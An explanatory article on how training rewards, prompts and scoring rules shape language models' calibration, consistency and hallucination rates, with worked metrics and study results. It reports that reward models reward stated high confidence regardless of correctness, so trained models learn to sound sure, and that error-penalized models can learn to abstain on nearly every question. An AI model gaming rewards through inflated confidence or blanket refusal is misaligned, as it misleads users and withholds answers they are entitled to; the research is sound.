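# How constraints on language models affect calibration, consistency and hallucination

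## Hallucination, calibration and consistency, and how they are measured

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their false answers tend to be as fluent as their true ones, and researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. How well a user can guard against them depends on the model's calibration and consistency. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Consistency is whether it gives the same answer when someone repeats the question.

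A constraint is anything that narrows what a model says or how it says it. Training rewards make some kinds of answer more likely, and scoring rules may penalize a wrong answer more than no answer. An operator can instruct a model to answer only when confident, confine it to supplied documents, require a fixed output format, or add a notice that someone will record or review its work. Any of these constraints may reduce false statements and may also shift calibration and consistency.

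### How a language model produces an answer

A model works with tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

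Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If $s(w)$ is the model's raw score for token $w$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$P_T(w)=\frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'}e^{s(w')/T}}$$

so a low $T$ piles nearly all the probability on the top token and a high $T$ spreads it out. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* continue the words "The city of Paris is" both ways: greedy decoding yields "the capital of France", while unrestricted sampling yields "accordion Tuesday gravel". Under sampling, the same question can also produce a different answer each time.

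The probabilities come first from pretraining, which produces a base model by training it to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Statements in the text aren't labeled as true or false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true, because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, fit no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper predicts that a base model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

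Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then usually reward the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. A system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. Jurafsky and Martin give a minimal example: "You are a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. Answer concisely and correctly." Unlike post-training, a system prompt doesn't change the model itself, only the text from which the model predicts the next token. An instruction to be careful adds no new facts about the world to that text, though a document placed beside it may.

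### False statements and withheld answers

In the broad sense, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its stated source does not support. Kalai and colleagues separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. They give an example of each from DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in May 2025. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. When they asked for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts, although his birthday is in autumn.

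*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes a narrower definition of hallucination that covers only confident errors. Under this definition, a false date given as "possibly 15 June" would be a mistaken guess, not a hallucination. The distinction has some merit, because "possibly" at least warns the user. But the broader definition is more useful for judging constraints, because it lets us distinguish a constraint that removed the false date from one that only hedged it.

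Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". Over-abstention means declining a question that the model could have answered correctly. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for the limits of a model's knowledge, records refusals for safety or policy reasons separately from abstention for lack of knowledge. A model can also abstain from only part of an answer, which a simple count of refusals does not capture. In an example from *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), one date is missing, and an answer that leaves out the date but states the location supported by the evidence gives the user more information than refusing the whole question.

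### Where confidence can be read

A language model has no single confidence gauge. Researchers read confidence in three main places, and the readings can disagree.

A language model assigns a probability to each token in its answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole string, which researchers often adjust for length. This is the probability of a particular wording rather than of the fact it expresses. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that probability is divided between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although both are right. One way around this is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". They call this P(True). They also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer,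 before generating one.

Verbalised confidence is a probability or degree of certainty the model states in words or figures, such as "I am 80% sure". It is easy to get from any chatbot and is usually the only indication of confidence a user sees. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, or the reverse, so a study has to specify which it measured.

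Researchers can measure agreement between samples without access to the model's probabilities or a statement of confidence from the model. They ask the same question ten or fifteen times, group answers that mean the same, and use the size of the largest group (or the spread across groups) as the signal. Three different birthdays for one person in three attempts strongly suggest that the model lacks the information. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, however. *Training-Free Interventions* notes that agreement among samples from one model is less independent than agreement with a good external record.

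### Calibration in numbers

A model is calibrated if, among the answers that it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size $n_m$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

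The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

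Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five and gets four right, then states 60% confidence on the other five and gets two right.

- For the ECE, the gaps are 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. The model is overconfident in both groups.
- For the Brier score, the four right answers at 90% add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81. The two right answers at 60% add 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing by ten gives 0.225.
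- For AUROC, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer is ahead in 2. That gives (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

Now leave the ten answers exactly as they are and change only the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
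| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five answers, 40% on five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

A model that gets six of ten answers right is perfectly calibrated if it states 60% confidence every time, but its confidence doesn't show which six are right. A model that knew nothing about a set of true-or-false questions could likewise get a low ECE by stating 50% every time. The Brier score distinguishes such models from ones whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it combines this ability with calibration, so an improvement could come from either. The ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the answers, which makes small differences between studies hard to interpret.

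Yona and colleagues think that the real bottleneck is discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its least confident answers to bring errors down to 5% also removed 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss would still be about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from 0.95 upwards. The published values they collected for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. This is a simulation, and the exact losses depend on how confidence is distributed, but they seem right that even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many right answers to reduce its errors.

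Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none. They describe the review as illustrative.

### Consistent and wrong

Consistency means giving the same answer when a question is repeated, reworded or challenged, and each of these is a separate test. Greedy decoding can make an answer repeatable, but *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that even with randomness switched off, models often answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when it is reworded with the same meaning.

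A model can give the same answer consistently and still be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, chose the same wrong option under all five styles of prompt on 77 of 200 medical exam questions. How well consistency indicates correctness also depends a good deal on difficulty. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which examined models that carry out tasks in several steps, consistent behaviour tended to accompany correct results overall, but on the hard tasks 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behaviour ended in a wrong answer.

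Agreement between samples is a limited measure of confidence, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 further samples all mean the same and are all wrong. They tested four small open models with a detector based on how much the meaning varies across samples. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied between samples, and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. Part of this drop follows from the definition, because the detector looks for disagreement and self-consistent errors have none. Stronger evidence comes from P(True), which does not rely on repeated sampling but also did worse on the self-consistent errors for every model. If a model has firmly learned a falsehood, its confidence signals may all be high.

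### One hundred questions, two models

When models may abstain, each question can be answered right, answered wrong or left unanswered, so accuracy alone doesn't describe the result. For example, suppose that on the same 100 questions, model A gets 60 right and 38 wrong and abstains on 2, while model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 35. The numbers of right, wrong and unanswered questions are $r$, $w$ and $u$, and their total is $N$.

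| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $r/N$ | 60% | 55% |
| Coverage (share attempted) | $(r+w)/N$ | 98% | 65% |
| Selective accuracy (share of attempts that are right) | $r/(r+w)$ | 61% | 85% |
| Wrong among all questions | $w/N$ | 38% | 10% |
| Wrong among questions not answered correctly | $w/(w+u)$ | 95% | 22% |
| Right minus wrong | $r-w$ | 22 | 45 |

Model A has higher accuracy and coverage, and model B does better on every other measure. Which is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns nothing, B scores higher than A when the penalty is more than about 0.18 points, because B gives 5 fewer right answers but 28 fewer wrong ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two real models that differ in the same way. On a factual test, the older o4-mini got 24% right and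 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong.

A hallucination rate means little unless its denominator is given. Model A's rate could correctly be reported as 38% of all questions, 39% of the questions it attempted, or 95% of the questions it did not get right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the last of these denominators and includes partly correct answers in it. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, instead reports the share of non-correct responses on which a model abstains, which would be 5% for A and 78% for B.

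Each of these measures also has a degenerate case. A model that never answers makes no errors, and its selective accuracy is undefined. Its score for right minus wrong answers is 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

### More knowledge, or a higher threshold

The table is not enough to tell why model B makes fewer errors. B might have learned different facts, or it might be model A with a higher confidence threshold for answering. A model with such a threshold answers if its confidence is above that level and abstains otherwise. Raising the threshold reduces wrong answers without adding any knowledge, and it normally reduces right answers too.

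Suppose B is A with a filter that withholds 33 of A's 98 answers, 5 of them right and 28 wrong. A filter that withheld 33 answers at random would leave about 40 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Wrong answers would still fall from 38 to 25, which could be reported as a third fewer hallucinations. But selective accuracy would stay at 61%, because the random filter is as likely to withhold a right answer as a wrong one.

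Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, gives each part a number. Let $H$ be the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstains, and $F$ the share of cases calling for an answer in which it abstains anyway. With $z$ as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the sensitivity $d'$ and the criterion $c$ are

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

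Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the model separates the two kinds of case, and the criterion, $c$, measures where it sets its threshold. Under this convention, a model with a higher $c$ answers more readily. B's filter removes 28 of 38 wrong answers and 5 of 60 right ones, so its $d'$ is about 2.0. The random filter has equal $H$ and $F$, so its $d'$ is 0.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) applied these formulas to models that act on a user's behalf, counting a decision not to act as an abstention. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, $d'$ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32) while $c$ rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model was more willing to act but only slightly better at telling when it should. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, both rose, $d'$ from 1.37 to 1.78 and $c$ from 0.13 to 0.47.

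Sensitivity can improve without a model learning more facts. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, left an answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. Compared with a filter based on the model's own P(True), the selector raised coverage on one set of trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of wrong answers among those shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. The gain came from a better signal of which answers to trust. It did not carry over fully to a second set of questions, where the selector beat the filter but scored worse than a system that never answers. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions so far has come from models that hold more facts, and little from models that better recognise which facts they lack.

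A constraint can also change only the wording of an answer, leaving the facts and the threshold the same. For example, the model might give the same false date but put "I believe" in front of it. This hedge helps the user if the model adds it mostly to wrong answers. If the model adds it to every answer, it doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones, just as stating 60% on all ten answers didn't.

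A constraint can lower a hallucination rate by adding knowledge (of the facts, or of which answers to trust), by moving the threshold for answering, or by changing only the wording. Three comparisons help distinguish these cases. Making the model answer every question, with and without the constraint, shows whether the constraint helps it get more of them right. Plotting selective accuracy against coverage shows whether the model abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong or just abstains more often. Removing the hedges from the answers before grading shows whether the underlying claims have changed.

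## Preference training and the loss of calibration

Most assistants go through a stage of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer. This constraint can affect accuracy, calibration and consistency at once. In most tests since 2022, the finished assistants were more accurate than their base models but worse calibrated. Researchers still disagree about which step of post-training worsens calibration.

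### From ratings to a reward

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict good responses to instructions token by token. Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then adds three steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person (or another model standing in for one) marks which is better.
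2. The developer trains a reward model on these comparisons. It is usually a copy of the language model, altered so that it outputs a single score for an answer instead of predicting the next token.
3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A penalty normally keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

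In the second step, let $R(x,y)$ be the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The reward model's loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other answer's. The formula has no term for truth, so the scores reflect truth only as far as the raters noticed it. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers.

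### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

Suppose that on some kind of question a model has two candidate answers. Its favourite is right 60% of the time and the other is right 40% of the time. Let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns to its favourite. If a developer trains it to predict the correct answers, as in pretraining, the expected loss is

$$-0.6\ln p-0.4\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=0.6$, the calibrated value. If the developer instead gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, the expected reward is

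$$0.6p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.2p$$

which is highest at $p=1$. The model does best by giving its favourite every time. This raises the accuracy of its sampled answers from 52% to 60%, but it now assigns 100% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes the general version of this argument: predicting given text promotes calibration, while PPO, DPO and similar methods degrade it by exploiting the reward.

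The penalty for drifting stops the model short of certainty. If $\pi_0$ is the model before preference training and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and drift is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

If preference training mostly rewards answers to which the model already gave high probability, its effect resembles lowering the temperature. For example, raising each probability to the power 2.5 and rescaling turns a split of 80% and 20% into 97% and 3%. Two samples would then agree 94% of the time instead of 68%. The model would look more consistent without having learned anything new, and agreement between its samples would be weaker evidence that the answer is right.

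### The early evidence

In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested the calibration of a model that Anthropic had trained on preferences to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor. They then raised the temperature of its probabilities to 2.5, which, for example, turns 97% and 3% into 80% and 20%. This single temperature largely fixed the calibration on three different evaluations. It didn't change which answer was most probable, so the model's best guesses were as accurate as before.

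The result suggests that training preserved much of the information about uncertainty but distorted its scale. Correcting token probabilities does little for someone who sees only the chatbot's words, though, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature adjustment could undo.

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which tested GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to each of the letters A to D. The ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. An average gap of seven percentage points between confidence and accuracy isn't enormous, but it is about ten times the original gap.

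The same report found that post-training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, though OpenAI hadn't checked whether its preference-training data contained those questions. Post-training seems to have made the model less likely to repeat common falsehoods while making its probabilities a worse guide to its remaining errors. However, the calibration plots compare the model only before and after all post-training, so they don't show whether instruction tuning or preference training was responsible.

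### Which step does the damage

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured the effects of instruction tuning and PPO separately on LLaMA-7B, a small open model. They compared the model's token probabilities with its accuracy on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia articles and on MMLU. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse. Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, did the most harm. Conversations written by volunteers did less, and after one pass through them the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, though further passes reversed this. Applying PPO to the model tuned on Alpaca did not make calibration significantly worse.

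This doesn't conflict with the GPT-4 result, which covers both steps together. It is also only weak evidence that preference training is harmless. To save computing power, Zhu and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Their experiments show that LoRA protects calibration during instruction tuning, so it may have done the same during PPO. Their preference data also came from GPT-4's rankings rather than people's.

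Later work attributes more of the loss of calibration to preference training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) followed a version of Llama 3.1 8B from pretraining through instruction tuning to DPO, and found it significantly overconfident after DPO. It also argues that models fine-tuned further for performance enter a "non-calibratable regime", and adds a calibration term to the training loss for these models. *Know When You're Wrong* nearly reverses the 2023 conclusion, reporting that a further round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning restored calibration on seven benchmark tasks.

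Overfitting may explain much of this disagreement about supervised fine-tuning. Training a model to predict text favours calibration on text like the training data. A model trained repeatedly on a small, repetitive dataset can become very confident in those responses without becoming more accurate elsewhere. That would fit the findings that Alpaca did the most harm and that calibration usually worsened with each pass.

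More recent models still show the overall loss of calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models with their base versions on MMLU. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base model and once in the chat format, which labels each piece of text as coming from the user or the assistant.

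| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format | Accuracy, base to chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% to 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% to 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% to 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% to 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% to 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% to 74% |

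On average, post-training raised the ECE by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. The increase ranged from 0.05 for the larger Llama model to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma, so how the developer post-trains a model probably matters as much as whether it is post-trained at all. Because these were finished models, the comparison can't separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training either.

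The post-trained models were also less well calibrated than the base models when asked to state their confidence as a percentage. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format. Both figures are high partly because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Sharpening explains why token probabilities become too extreme, but it doesn't directly explain why an assistant says it is 90% sure when it shouldn't be. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, trace this to the reward model. They first asked two small models, before and after preference training, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on everyday multiple-choice questions. The ratings were fairly spread out before the training and clustered near the top after it.

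To find out whether rewards could cause this, Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line to each answer stating a confidence score, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When the two answers were identical except for this line, the reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, even if the answer was bad. They also picked the worse of two different answers much more often when it was given high confidence and the better one low confidence. Leng and colleagues point out that the data for training reward models seldom contains stated confidence, so reward models don't learn from it that "Confidence: 9" is bad on a wrong answer. A language model trained against such rewards can gain reward by stating high confidence every time.

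They tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model on copies of each answer with high and low confidence attached, so that it scores high confidence above low on preferred answers and the reverse on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores during PPO. The program removes the confidence statement, obtains a score $\hat r$ for the bare answer and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With stated confidence $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

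$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. The signs are reversed for an answer one point below average.

These are the results for Llama3-8B on the everyday multiple-choice questions, when it answered without writing out its reasoning:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
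|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| Standard PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO with requests for confidence, ordinary reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO with the retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO with corrected scores | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

Leng and colleagues describe standard PPO as harmful to calibration, but their figures for this model don't really show that. Its ECE fell in nine of 12 comparisons across six test sets and two prompt styles, partly because PPO made the model more accurate. If a model's stated confidence is near 100% whatever the question, its ECE is roughly its error rate, so its ECE falls as it gets more questions right.

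The third row is better evidence for the proposed mechanism, because in that run the ordinary reward model scored answers that included stated confidence. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) rose from about 93% after instruction tuning to almost 100%. The AUROC fell to 0.51, so stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

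Correcting the scores lowered average confidence to about 82%, much closer to the accuracy of 77%, but the AUROC barely changed from its starting point. The model had learned a more suitable overall level of confidence but was no better at identifying its own mistakes. Both remedies also rely on the reward model's estimate of answer quality, whereas rewards based on comparing stated confidence with known correct answers would target calibration directly.

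### Confidence in one's own answers

The chat format introduces a further bias. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that a language model normally has no explicit way to tell text it wrote from text someone else supplied. The labels in a chat provide one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect of these labels by placing an answer to a question in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asking each model how likely the answer was to be correct.

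The six open models were more confident in an answer labelled as their own. The average difference on MMLU was 16 percentage points when the researchers used P(True), 18 when they asked for a percentage and 27 when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model they tested, showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. We would expect the opposite if the models were mainly deferring to the user, as they sometimes do under pressure.

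In the MMLU test, the "own" answer was often one the model wouldn't have chosen, because the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn. The wording of the percentage prompts also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. But the bias also appeared on questions without listed options, where the average differences ranged from 8 to 20 points. On school mathematics problems, though, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B showed differences of three points or less on most measures.

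The proposed fix is to put the model's answer in a user's message before asking for a confidence estimate. It needs no retraining, and a user could try it by pasting the answer into a new conversation. On MMLU it lowered the open models' average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked, and GPT-5.2's by 0.08 to 0.11. Some overconfidence from training remains. Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% with the answers in the assistant's turn, and still between 135% and 243% with the answers in the user's message.

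## Penalties for wrong answers in tests and in training

A reward model scores how good an answer looks to raters, so it can reward confident wrong answers. Grading against an answer key avoids this problem, but if "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues think this is a large part of why hallucinations persist after post-training, and they propose penalizing wrong answers in the tests that developers compete on. Other researchers have added such penalties to training. Some report far fewer wrong answers and modestly fewer right ones, but in 2026 two groups found that a penalized model can also learn to abstain on almost every question.

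### Why pretraining leaves errors

Kalai and colleagues first ask why a base model makes errors at all. They compare writing valid statements with a task that is in some sense easier, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. The sorting test draws a valid statement from the training distribution half the time and a random error the other half. Any base model can do the sorting: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

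$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of real text they make up.

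The sorter can make two kinds of mistake: accepting an error or rejecting a valid statement. The model generates each accepted error with probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability of generating one of them. If $\delta$ is zero, the share of valid text rejected equals the total probability the model gives to statements below the threshold. Valid statements contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to that total, and errors contribute the rest. Each kind of statement comes up half the time, so the two shares add up to twice the sorting error, and the bound follows.

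Birthdays show how strong the bound can be. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. If a birthday never appears in the training text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the others, so the sorting error approaches one half and the bound approaches 100%.

Facts that appear exactly once matter because they indicate how many facts are missing. Alan Turing devised the estimate: if 20% of the birthdays in a large sample of text appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays in further text will be new. A calibrated base model has to reserve about that much probability for birthdays it hasn't seen, and it can only spread it over dates at random. For $N$ training examples, of which a share $s$ are facts seen once, the theorem states that with probability of at least 99%

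$$\text{err}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

With $s$ at 20% and 100 million examples, this guarantees an error rate of about 18% minus $\delta$. With one million examples it guarantees only about 8%, so the rule that a 20% share of facts seen once means a 20% hallucination rate is most accurate for very large datasets.

The bound applies only to calibrated base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, but its calibration error $\delta$ is large. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small because, if $\delta$ were large, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would reduce the training loss. This kind of calibration concerns the probability of generating whole statements, and it doesn't prevent a finished assistant from abstaining or from stating well-calibrated confidence in words.

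Models also make errors that don't come from rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscount to a poor model of the task rather than missing information.

### When guessing pays

Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and an abstention earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero, even when the question asks for a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use this grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

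This shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. Tests affect a model only if developers train for them or use the scores to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues think developers do this, and that adding a few hallucination tests would achieve little while the main scoreboards still reward guessing.

Their alternative is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

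$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the expected score is $4p-3$. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The September 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) Setting $t$ to zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

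Some school exams have long used negative marking. What is newer in the proposal is stating the confidence target in the instructions and doing so in mainstream tests, such as SWE-bench, in which models repair software. If a test penalizes errors by an unstated amount, which model is best depends on an unstated target. If the target is stated, one model can do best at every target by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers at different targets, without asking the model for a probability.

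Scoring with a confidence target reverses the ranking of OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short and often obscure factual questions. Kalai and colleagues published the first three rows below, and the scores are calculated from the formula.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, $t=0$ | 24 | 22 |
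| Points per 100 questions, $t=0.5$ | −51 | −4 |
| Points per 100 questions, $t=0.75$ | −201 | −56 |

The older o4-mini scores higher under ordinary grading, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher at any target above about 4%. But gpt-5-thinking-mini is right on only 46% of the questions it attempts, so at a target of 50% it would still score lower than a model that never answers. Either model might attempt fewer questions if the instructions stated the penalty. The comparison can't show what caused the difference, because the two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess. Training experiments are better evidence because they can change only the reward.

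### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers train many reasoning models with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer matches a key. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this reward so that it also depends on stated confidence. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

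$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

which is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when $q=p$, that is, when the model states its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%, while an answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09.

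The correctness term is necessary because a model rewarded only for low squared error could get a perfect score by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty can bring this problem back even with the correctness term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

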